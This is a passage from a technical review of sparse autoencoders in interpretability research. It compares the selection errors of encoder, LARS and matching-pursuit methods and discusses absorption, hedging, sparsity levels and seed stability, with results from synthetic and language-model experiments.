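LARS and orthogonal matching pursuit both compute a residual after each change, but an SAE works in one pass and never computes one. Suppose an activation is d + 0.5g, where g is orthogonal to d, and the dictionary also contains a near-copy of d whose cosine similarity to d is 0.99. The scores are 1 for d, 0.99 for the copy and 0.5 for g, so keeping the two largest selects d and its copy. LARS selects d and then g, just as it passed over the copies of the refusal neuron. An SAE can avoid the duplicate only if training has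 produced encoder weights that distinguish d from its copy.

### The amortisation gap

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as "amortised" sparse inference. The encoder learns to produce codes during training, so each new activation then needs only one pass through the encoder. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same activation and dictionary. It is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best code every time.

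*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard SAE encoder is not flexible enough to always recover the correct latent values. The smallest case has three atoms, d₁, d₂ and d₃, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, with at most two present at once. Let w be the encoder weights for the first latent. This latent should be 1 for both d₁ and d₁ + d₂, so the dot product of w with d₂ must be 0. Comparing d₁ with d₁ + d₃ shows that the dot product of w with d₃ must also be 0. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃, and with zero weights the latent can't respond to d₁.

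For the general proof, suppose there are N atoms in M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and the encoder receives each atom on its own. By the argument above, the encoder's outputs before the ReLU must form a table with nonzero numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which has N independent rows. But these outputs are a linear function of M-dimensional activations, so the table can have at most M independent rows. Iterative methods avoid this limit because they use the activation repeatedly, and in many such cases they can recover the code exactly.

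The theorem concerns exact values, but an encoder can identify the right atoms without recovering those values. If the encoder weights in the plane example are the atoms themselves, the activation d₁ + d₂ gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Keeping the two largest scores selects the correct pair but halves both coefficients, though a least-squares refit would correct them. A ReLU encoder with the same weights can miss an atom. For d₁ + 3d₂, the first atom's score is −0.5, so its latent is zero.

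The theorem is also a worst-case result. Some activations must get the wrong code, but the theorem doesn't bound how many or how large the errors are. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier work in which a one-layer encoder recovers most randomly drawn codes if its weights start close to the true dictionary.

### How large the gap is in practice

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap by generating data from 16 sources, with exactly three active at a time, and mixing them into eight measurements. The sources represent the true latents, and the measurements represent the entries of an activation. They computed a score by pairing each learned latent with a true source and averaging the absolute correlations, so a perfect match scores 1.

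The first experiment trained encoders directly on the true codes, which removed the need to learn a dictionary. An encoder with one extra layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard SAE encoder. The gap was slightly larger in a bigger test with 1,000 sources, 200 measurements and 20 active sources.

O'Neill and colleagues next supplied the true dictionary but not the codes. The extra-layer encoders scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE encoder. Inference-time optimisation, which keeps an SAE's dictionary but replaces its encoder with a search for the best code for each activation, scored highest. They credit the technique to a 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

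In the last test, the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, as they do on a real network. Inference-time optimisation did no better than the SAE or the extra-layer encoder. A better search, which had helped a great deal with the true dictionary, therefore hardly helped with one that an SAE had learned. Sparse coding, which searches for the codes throughout training and so learns a different dictionary, scored more than 10 percent higher than all three of these methods.

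In an appendix to the same paper, O'Neill and colleagues run LARS itself, through scikit-learn's dictionary learning, on data generated in the same way. LARS recovered both the codes and the atoms better than their own SAEs, extra-layer encoders and gradient-based sparse coding. This is the closest there is to a direct comparison between LARS and SAEs, but it has two weaknesses. They describe their own implementations as far from optimal. They also drew the active values from a normal distribution, so about half are negative. ReLU latents can't represent negative values, whereas scikit-learn's codes can be negative by default, which may explain part of LARS's lead.

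On a real network, the more thorough search had no clear advantage. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on activations from one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions. For each method, a language model wrote explanations of 500 randomly chosen latents, and a second copy used each explanation to predict where the latent would be active. The median F1 of these predictions was about 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative sparse-coding method, and 0.83 for the extra-layer encoder. They attribute the iterative method's result to poor tuning. But this test measures how easily a person or model can describe a latent, and an easily described latent can still be active on the wrong inputs for the role its atom plays.

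### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

Two studies from 2026 kept a learned dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs with heavily compressed dictionaries on the open models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. It scores them by how well the language model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals, with 1 meaning no loss. With the most compressed dictionary, replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit raised the score by 0.073 on Qwen and 0.118 on Llama. The paper concludes that the encoder causes most of the shortfall. However, orthogonal matching pursuit processes only 13,000 tokens a second on one graphics card, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

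In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors to the dictionary. They built synthetic activations from up to 10,000 known concepts and withheld some combinations from training. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 only with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pairs concepts 1 and 3. They also ran FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves the same lasso problem as the lasso version of LARS.

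With the true dictionary, FISTA's codes predicted a label on the withheld combinations with about 97 percent accuracy, regardless of the number of concepts. With an SAE's learned dictionary, FISTA recovered the concepts no better than the SAE's own encoder did. Starting the search from the encoder's code instead of from zero made no meaningful difference. Many of the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, and selecting different atoms from the same dictionary could not correct that.

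The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. The test on Qwen and Llama measured how accurately the chosen atoms rebuild the activation, which a better search over the same atoms nearly always improves. Only a synthetic test can check whether the chosen atoms match the concepts present, and in that test a better search made little difference unless the dictionary was right. The synthetic evidence is more relevant to whether the wrong features get credit, although real activations may not be sums of fixed directions.

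In the decoy example, the lasso picks the decoy at every penalty, so closing the amortisation gap completely would not prevent this error. But decoys require an atom that overlaps strongly with several others that are active together, and the good results with the true dictionary suggest that such atoms were rare in these synthetic data. They may be more common in learned dictionaries, some of which contain pairs of nearly identical atoms.

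Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried per-activation search on real language models, using a dictionary learned partly with FISTA. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, logistic regression on these codes averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents and 95.6 percent for the raw activations. The search therefore works with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. But the gain over raw activations is tiny, and the gain over the SAE can't be credited to better selection, because the dictionaries differ as well as the codes.

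### Matching pursuit as an encoder

Another approach builds the search into the SAE from the start, so the dictionary and the selection rule develop together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which has no separate encoder weights. The MP-SAE subtracts a learned constant vector from the activation, then runs matching pursuit on the rest for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, it picks the atom that has the largest dot product with what remains of the activation and subtracts that atom's contribution.

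Training then adjusts the atoms to make the final residual small. Each subtraction leaves a residual at right angles to the atom just picked, so the method can't pick that atom again immediately, and a near-copy of it will score low. If the copy's cosine similarity to the picked atom is 0.99, its next score is at most 0.14 times the residual's length. In the near-copy example above, the MP-SAE picks d and then g.

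Each round reduces the error or leaves it unchanged, so a user can also run more rounds than the SAE used in training. TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents, can get worse when the user raises k.

The paper's argument for this design concerns hierarchies, in which a general concept such as "animal" has more specific ones below it. Its synthetic test has 20 concepts. Eleven are general, and three of those have three specific concepts each. The directions for concepts at different levels are at right angles, while those at the same level may overlap. When overlap was low, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs (the latter keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs) merged specific concepts with their general ones. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones capture general concepts, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations within them. Only the MP-SAE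 recovered both the separation between levels and the relations within them. At high overlap, it also lost accuracy on both.

On four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT), the MP-SAE rebuilt activations more accurately than the other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Its dictionaries were more coherent, but the atoms it used together on any one input overlapped less. The paper measures this with the Babel function, the largest total of absolute cosine similarities between one atom and any r others. Tropp's error bound for orthogonal matching pursuit applies only when this total is small for the whole dictionary. An MP-SAE's dictionary may be too coherent for such guarantees, so the low overlap among the atoms it chooses is not evidence that they are the right ones.

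### Does greed help or hurt?

Subtracting each atom prevents duplicates, but the first pick has nothing to correct it. It is the atom with the largest dot product, which is also the top choice of a one-pass encoder that uses the atoms as its weights. On the decoy activation d₁ + d₂, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Coefficient of d₁ | Coefficient of d₂ | Decoy | Squared length explained |
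|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, two largest scores | 1 | 0 | 1.27 | 50% |
| Matching pursuit, two rounds | 0.19 | 0 | 1.27 | 83% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two rounds | 0.32 | 0 | 1.07 | 84% |
| The true pair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The greedy methods rebuild the activation much better than the one-pass encoder but misidentify its atoms in the same way. In a third round, matching pursuit also gives d₂ a coefficient of 0.19. The residual then has a dot product of 0 with each true atom and −0.24 with the decoy.

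Classic matching pursuit picks the atom whose dot product has the largest absolute value, so in the fourth round it would lower the decoy's coefficient by 0.24. It would then keep correcting the three coefficients until the decoy's was almost zero. But the MP-SAE picks the largest signed dot product. With these three atoms the largest is now 0, so the decoy's coefficient stays at 1.27. In a dictionary with thousands of atoms, the MP-SAE would instead go on to wrongly pick unrelated atoms that happen to cancel the decoy's excess.

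The companion paper by Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, may show a real case of broad atoms being picked first. They trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and ten rounds per image. The atoms that the MP-SAE picked early looked like whole digits, and later ones looked like pen strokes that refined the shape. Costa and colleagues see this as a useful progression from coarse to fine. The decoy example also predicts this pattern, since a whole-digit atom overlaps with several strokes at once and so outscores each of them. We can't tell from MNIST whether the early picks are errors, because there is no known correct description of a handwritten digit to compare them with.

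*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether SAEs recover known concepts. It generates activations from 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with realistic correlations between concepts and a hierarchy covering 10,880 of them. Several kinds of SAE were trained on these activations, each with 4,096 latents. The MP-SAEs explained the most variance but were poor at recovering the true directions, and their latents were poor detectors of the true concepts. Matryoshka SAEs had mediocre reconstruction but the best detection, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, still well below the 0.974 of logistic regression probes trained on the true labels.

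The most informative result came from varying the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the concepts' directions overlap more. The other SAEs then explained less of the variance, but the MP-SAEs explained more, even as they got worse at detecting the true concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the MP-SAEs use chance overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

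By a rough calculation, if the atoms point in random directions, the best of 4,096 removes about 2 percent of the squared length of an unrelated residual in 768 dimensions, and about 5 percent in 256 dimensions. A method that searches the whole dictionary in every round gets such a reduction each time, whether or not the atom it picks is related to the input. An encoder that never computes a residual can't exploit these reductions as effectively.

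This seems to contradict the 20-concept test, in which the MP-SAE did best on a hierarchy. The small test has few atoms and therefore few chance overlaps to exploit. The larger test also has four times as many concepts as each SAE has latents, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider realistic for language models.

Results on language models agree with the larger test. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) found that MP-SAEs scored notably worse than ordinary SAEs on sparse probing tasks, with either one latent or 16. Although the design is claimed to handle hierarchies well, MP-SAEs also seemed very prone to absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. This evidence suggests that greedy selection does more harm than good for identifying concepts, though it remains a good way to reconstruct activations from few atoms. *From Flat to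 Hierarchical* presents the MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchies rather than a superior design, and it lists greedy selection among the limitations.

### Unstable codes and dead latents

Coherence causes a different problem for SAEs, even if the lasso would choose the right atoms. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) treat SAE training as an attempt to train a one-layer encoder to reproduce the lasso's solutions. They argue that this fails when similar atoms make those solutions too sensitive to small changes in the activation.

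For two atoms, as for the two neurons in the LARS example, the gap between their least-squares coefficients is the difference between their scores, divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is their cosine similarity. Changing that difference by 0.01 changes the gap by 0.02 when ρ is 0.5, by 0.20 when ρ is 0.95 and by 1.00 when ρ is 0.99. A one-layer encoder has to reproduce this sensitivity with one fixed set of weights, which must also give correct responses for every other combination of atoms.

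According to Chaudhry and colleagues, the mismatch produces dead latents, which are inactive on every input. A ReLU latent whose input is always negative receives no training signal, so it can't recover. Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE, adds the elastic net's squared penalty to make the codes less sensitive, and varies the absolute-value penalty from latent to latent. A latent with a quarter of the average activity of the most active latents gets twice their penalty.

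Their synthetic test uses 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. Each atom mixes its own random direction with one direction that all atoms share, which lets the researchers set the typical cosine similarity between atoms. At a setting of 0, all the methods worked reasonably well. At 0.9, the results were:

| Active latents per input | SAE | Dead latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
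| about 16 | TopK | 97.7% | 47.0% |
| about 16 | adaptive elastic net | 40.9% | 50.7% |
| about 32 | TopK | 96.5% | 54.7% |
| about 32 | adaptive elastic net | 41.0% | 66.5% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage relative to normal practice. Researchers usually train TopK SAEs with an extra loss term that revives dead latents, but Chaudhry and colleagues used no such term for any method.

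On real models the benefit is less consistent and can come with a drop in explained variance. With about 32 active latents on Pythia 70M, the new SAE had 1.3 percent dead latents against 13.9 percent for TopK, but it explained 72 percent of the variance against TopK's 76. With about 16 active latents, it had more dead latents than TopK, 6.6 percent against 2.3. On Llama 3.1 8B with about 32 active latents, it reduced dead latents from 88 to 55 percent, but the variance explained fell from 51 to 20 percent.

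A wrongly chosen latent is active on an input that doesn't contain its concept. Dead latents are a separate problem because they are never selected, so an analyst can't credit them with anything. Instead, their concepts go missing or end up attributed to other latents. An SAE with no dead latents could still choose wrong latents on every input.

The irrepresentable condition holds when all pairs of atoms overlap equally, so if every cosine similarity in the synthetic test were exactly 0.9, the lasso could still find the right 16 atoms without noise. The high death rate in that test reflects how hard the codes are to learn, and does not show that the lasso itself selects the wrong atoms.

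The two problems overlap when most latents are dead. With 97.7 percent of its latents dead, TopK has only about 24 of 1,024 still working. These can't represent 1,024 concepts separately, so most of its choices must be wrong or blended. The adaptive elastic net SAE keeps about 600 working latents, so correct choices are possible but not guaranteed.

Its variable penalty could introduce errors of its own. The penalty depends on how active a latent is across all inputs, so a decoy that is often active is penalised less. The lasso variant that was consistent but inaccurate in the simulations by Nouraie and colleagues was similarly biased toward its earlier selections. Chaudhry and colleagues knew the true codes in their synthetic test, but they compared the SAEs on dead latents and reconstruction, not on how often each picked the right atoms.

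## Can correlated concepts corrupt the learned dictionary itself?

Correlated concepts can corrupt the dictionary because an SAE learns its atoms from data. When two concepts tend to occur together, training can replace the atom for one of them with a mixture of both. No selection method can then choose the right atom because it isn't in the dictionary, whereas in the decoy examples the right atoms were there and the method failed to select them.

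Suppose a general concept and a more specific one have directions p and c, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The dictionary contains p and the mixed atom (p + c)/√2, but not c. When both concepts are present, the activation is p + c, whose dot product is 1.41 with the mixed atom and 1 with p. LARS therefore starts by raising the mixed atom's coefficient. As it does, both atoms' correlations with the residual shrink by the same proportion, so p's stays lower until the residual reaches zero. The mixed atom ends with a coefficient of 1.41 and p with 0.

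Forward selection gives the same code, and the lasso gives a slightly shrunken version of it. All three codes leave out the general concept, and the fit gives no sign of the mistake because the reconstruction is perfect or nearly so. This may be part of why Barin-Pacela and colleagues gained so little from a better search over a dictionary that an SAE had learned.

### Absorption

Training tends to produce this mixed atom when the specific concept never occurs without the general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Their example is the word "short", which always starts with S. An SAE with one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" needs both for that word. If the "short" atom also contains the S direction, the "short" latent alone can reconstruct the activation just as well, and the S latent can stay at zero.

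The second arrangement does better on the training objective. With separate atoms, the activation p + c needs two latents of 1 each, for a total of 2. With the mixed atom, it needs one latent of 1.41, and the reconstruction error is zero either way. Inputs with only the general concept have the same total and error under both dictionaries. The mixed atom therefore lowers the total without adding error, as long as the specific concept never occurs alone. If it did, the mixed dictionary could reconstruct only half of the specific concept's squared length, so absorption depends on a hierarchy and not just on correlation.

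In a toy model, the researchers trained an SAE with four latents on four concepts with directions at right angles to each other. Concept 0 was present on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four.

The researchers then let concept 1 occur only alongside concept 0, still on 5 percent of inputs. The atom for concept 1 became a mixture of both concepts' directions, and latent 0 no longer fired when concept 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained concept 0. The atom for latent 0 still pointed in exactly the right direction, so an analyst who inspected only that atom would see nothing wrong.

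Chanin and colleagues tested real SAEs on the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. Most of their tests used Gemma 2 2B and the SAEs that Google DeepMind published for it. For each letter, they trained a logistic regression probe on the activations and found the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

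In one SAE, the main latent for the first letter S had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". A latent for that word was active instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. This harm disappeared when the researchers first removed the S direction from the latent's atom, so the "short" latent was supplying the letter as well as the word.

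An analyst who read only the S latent would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the first letter of "short". Setting that latent to zero would seem to confirm this, because the latent is already zero on that word and the model's output would not change.

Chanin and colleagues counted such cases by looking for words that the probe classified correctly but every main latent for the letter missed. They classed a case as absorption if one other latent had a much larger effect on the answer than any other, and its atom was at least slightly aligned with the probe. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakened.

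More training data doesn't seem to reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million activations from three language models. The SAEs trained on less data often showed less absorption than those trained on the full 500 million. This makes sense if a dictionary with absorption scores better on the training objective, since more data only makes the estimate of that objective more precise.

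### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each concept. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different problem that correlated concepts cause when the SAE has too few latents. A latent that should track one concept also picks up part of a correlated concept that has no latent of its own.

The simplest case has a single latent, whose encoder weights and atom are the same vector of length 1. A parent concept p occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with its child c on 10 percent. The child never occurs alone. If the atom makes an angle θ with p, the squared error is sin²θ on inputs with only the parent and 1 − sin 2θ on inputs with both. The expected error is therefore

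E(θ) = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

An atom that points exactly at the parent has an expected error of 0.100. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when the atom is turned 16.8 degrees towards the child, which makes it 0.957p + 0.290c. Some mixing always lowers the error, because turning the atom slightly towards the child reduces the error on the joint inputs in proportion to the angle but raises it on the other inputs only in proportion to the angle squared. If the two frequencies are swapped, so that the parent usually occurs with the child, the best atom is 0.76p + 0.65c, which weights the parent only slightly more than the child.

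The squared reconstruction error causes this, although researchers usually treat that part of the objective as a measure of quality. Penalising active latents doesn't discourage the effect, because the latent is active on the same inputs either way.

Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. In further single-latent tests, *Feature Hedging* reports that the atom included a positive component of a positively correlated concept unless the penalty was strong enough. With a negatively correlated concept, the atom included a negative component, and raising the penalty made no difference. An SAE with a latent for each concept recovered both despite these correlations.

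Language models probably represent more concepts than any SAE has latents, so some hedging is likely in all SAEs. To measure hedging, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old atoms contained parts of concepts that now had their own latents, they should lose those parts and move along the new atoms' directions. The researchers measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected along random directions.

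On Gemma 2 2B, they tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. The movement was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it never reached zero in the larger ones. The measure is indirect because it doesn't identify which concepts an atom had mixed. Still, it suggests that *Feature Hedging* is right that a wider SAE hedges less but absorbs more.

### The wrong number of active latents

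An SAE can also have enough latents but use too few of them on each input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this with 50 synthetic concepts whose directions were at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions. The concepts were randomly correlated, and an average of 11 were present at once. The researchers trained SAEs that allowed an average of 5, 11 or 18 active latents per input.

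With 11, the SAE recovered every concept. With 5, every latent mixed in parts of correlated concepts, and the latents for common concepts were affected most. With 18, many latents were still correct, but others became mixtures.

The SAE limited to 5 latents learned a wrong dictionary with a lower squared error (2.73) than the true dictionary had under the same limit (4.88). An atom that points partly towards the concepts that usually occur with its own can better make up for concepts that the limit leaves out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is below the true number of active concepts, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error. In a smaller test with five concepts, they started training from the correct atoms but allowed 1.8 active latents instead of the true 2, and training moved the atoms away from the correct directions.

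This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. Even if a training method found the true dictionary, this comparison could favour a mixed one. The matching-pursuit SAEs discussed earlier similarly reconstructed activations well but detected concepts poorly.

How the number of active latents changes during training also matters. An SAE that started with 20 and gradually came down to 11 recovered the right concepts, while one that started with 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong atoms.

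| | Absorption | Too few latents | Too few active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rewards it | the pressure to use few latents | squared rebuilding error | squared rebuilding error |
| Which concepts it affects | a specific concept that always comes with a general one | any correlated concepts | any correlated concepts |
| What goes wrong | the general latent misses some inputs, and the specific atom contains the general direction | an atom contains part of a concept that has no latent | atoms contain parts of one another's concepts |
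| What makes it worse | a wider dictionary or fewer active latents | a narrower dictionary | a stricter limit |

Nobody knows the true number of active concepts in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for it indirectly, using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms, which should rise when atoms contain parts of the same concepts. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the true number, 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it jumped when the number of active latents fell below about 200. Sparse probes on more than 100 labelled tasks also did best at around 200.

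The probing result is the stronger evidence, because the task labels don't depend on the dictionary's geometry. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents, so the paper concludes that most are too sparse. That seems plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish 200 as a precise target. In one Gemma layer the similarity stayed low over a wide range of values, and the paper describes the measure as better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. With 750 active latents, some Gemma latents seemed to improve while others got worse, so there may be no single value that suits every latent.

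### Do different seeds give the same dictionary?

The true features of a real network are unknown, but an analyst can retrain the SAE from another random starting point and check whether the same atoms return. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

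The SAEs shared only 42 percent of their latents on Pythia 160M, and 30 percent on Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear explanations, so having one doesn't guarantee that a latent will appear in another SAE.

Three later studies found more agreement: *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026). Their figures are not directly comparable because each study measures something different.

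| Study | Model and number of latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | share of latents that match on both encoder weights and atoms | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 16,384 | average cosine similarity of paired atoms | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | share of atoms that return in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 | share of atoms that return in both other runs | 64% |

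Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to what is achievable than to what is typical. Agreement was higher for more common latents, with average similarity rising from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

Studies disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs with an absolute-value penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, who reported that 81 percent of the ReLU SAE's latents were stable, compared with 52 percent for TopK at a similar number of active latents. However, their ReLU SAE explained less of the variance. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency and may explain part of the disagreement.

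Absorption is probably not the main cause of the instability. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training and fewer active latents both increase absorption, yet they also make SAEs agree more.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on 96 SAEs. About 10 percent of latents reappeared in at most 5 percent of the other runs. These unstable latents were active less often than stable ones and tended to respond to fragments of words, capitals or punctuation. Removing them harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. But together, the atoms of the unstable latents occupied nearly the same lower-dimensional part of activation space in every run.

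Correlated concepts can corrupt the learned dictionary when several of them share a few dimensions. In a synthetic test, researchers gave 80 concepts directions spread over 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to one plane within that space. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also recovered the plane, but split it into different atoms each time, so the atoms for those 20 concepts recurred only about a quarter of the time. An analyst who credits one such atom has found a real region of activation space, but the axes within it are arbitrary. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

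Longer training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the same GPT-2 setting, about 8 percent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction settles much earlier than the atoms do. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million activations rebuilt activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of its latents closely matched those of the longer-trained SAE. After training on 50 million, 29 percent did.

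Lim and colleagues found that atoms with close neighbours in the dictionary were reproduced more often than isolated atoms, contrary to their expectation. An atom with close neighbours might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they also checked whether matched latents were active at the same times. The activations of the best matches had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the second-best matches had almost none. Close neighbours can therefore be reproducible even if a greedy method would have trouble choosing between them.

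They also found that the share of stable latents fell from 64 percent with 64 active latents to 3 percent with 256. This may not conflict with the advice in *Sparse but Wrong* to use more active latents, because a number that suits Gemma 2 2B may be far too high for a model as small as Pythia 70M. Activations in Pythia 70M have only 512 entries, and 79 percent of the latents in the less sparse SAE were almost never active.

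Agreement between seeds is a poor test of whether an atom is right. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on 80 synthetic concepts. The atoms were close to the true directions, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77 because the spare latents allowed several good solutions. Absorption and hedging can also make runs agree on wrong atoms, because the objective rewards the same mixtures whatever the seed.

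### Attempted repairs

Since the objective rewards these mistakes, most fixes change the objective or restrict which latents can be active together. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* does both for vision models, which divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each. A normal SAE sums its error and penalty over patches, so shuffling the patches would not change the total. This amounts to assuming that the concepts in neighbouring patches are independent, although a patch of grass usually lies next to more grass. As a result, the latent for a concept is often inactive on parts of the object it should cover.

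The proposed Spatial-SAE splits each patch's code into a smooth part, estimated from the neighbouring patches, and a local part for what remains. Training penalises differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches, while the local parts can capture edges and small objects.

On synthetic images with known concepts, linking neighbouring patches in this way improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings, averaged over four types of SAE. The two TopK types improved in every setting and the ReLU type in about 86 percent. The images were designed to have spatial structure, which favours the new method, although the researchers avoided generating them from its exact assumptions. Three of the four types reconstructed the activations less accurately in every setting, as expected if the better reconstruction without linking came partly from mixing concepts.

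On DINOv2, a real vision model, the spatial TopK version raised the F1 of the best latent for each labelled class from 57.5 to 65 percent of a linear probe's F1. However, the repair links the same concept across positions and has no direct way to separate two different concepts that repeatedly occur in the same patch.

Matryoshka SAEs, a hierarchical design, reduce absorption more directly because the smallest of their nested dictionaries has to reconstruct activations without the specific latents. But *Feature Hedging* finds that this dictionary hedges more, because it is in effect a narrow SAE. Changing how much each level counts in training improves the balance between absorption and hedging but doesn't eliminate either.

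*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the latents. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can be active only when its parent is. If the "starts with S" latent is the parent of the "short" latent, "starts with S" can no longer be zero while "short" is active. Training periodically moves inactive latents to parents that have too few children.

On GPT-2 Small, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar amounts of absorption. Both had less than TopK SAEs, while matching-pursuit SAEs had more. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations more accurately than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs.

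Two latents can be active together without being parent and child. In one Tree SAE, a latent for political parties was active only when a latent for times and dates was weakly active too. Cao and colleagues therefore also checked whether both atoms were among the five most similar to a probe for the child's concept. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other designs, but Cao and colleagues devised the test themselves, and Tree SAEs are designed to meet it. Some of the tree's pairs still failed, and the rigid structure left many latents dead. Each level must also rebuild the activation without the levels below it, as in a Matryoshka SAE, so the upper levels may hedge in the same way, though the main comparisons don't measure hedging.

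Gerasimov and colleagues tried to repair the instability instead. They pooled atoms from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE initialized with them. It explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But pooling keeps the atoms that most runs learn, and those could include an atom for "short" that contains the S direction.

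## Are the selected features the ones the model uses?

A perfect dictionary and selection method would prevent selection errors but not causal errors. A unit can hold information that nothing later in the network uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) presents a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. How much a regression can show about which features the model uses depends partly on where its response variable comes from.

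### Labels of the input and outputs of the model

Gurnee and colleagues' probes predicted properties of the input, such as whether a text is French. These properties are fixed before the model runs, so the units' activations can be effects of them but not causes. A refusal score is based on the model's response, which is produced after the units activate, so the units may help cause the response.

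*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) gives separate rules for what a researcher can conclude from tests of one unit at a time, such as mean difference, and from models that fit all the units together, such as a probe. The paper covers brain recordings, but the rules also apply elsewhere.

| Finding | The response is a label of the input | The response is the model's output |
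|---|---|---|
| The unit is related to the response when tested alone | the concept affects the unit | the unit affects the output, or the two share a cause |
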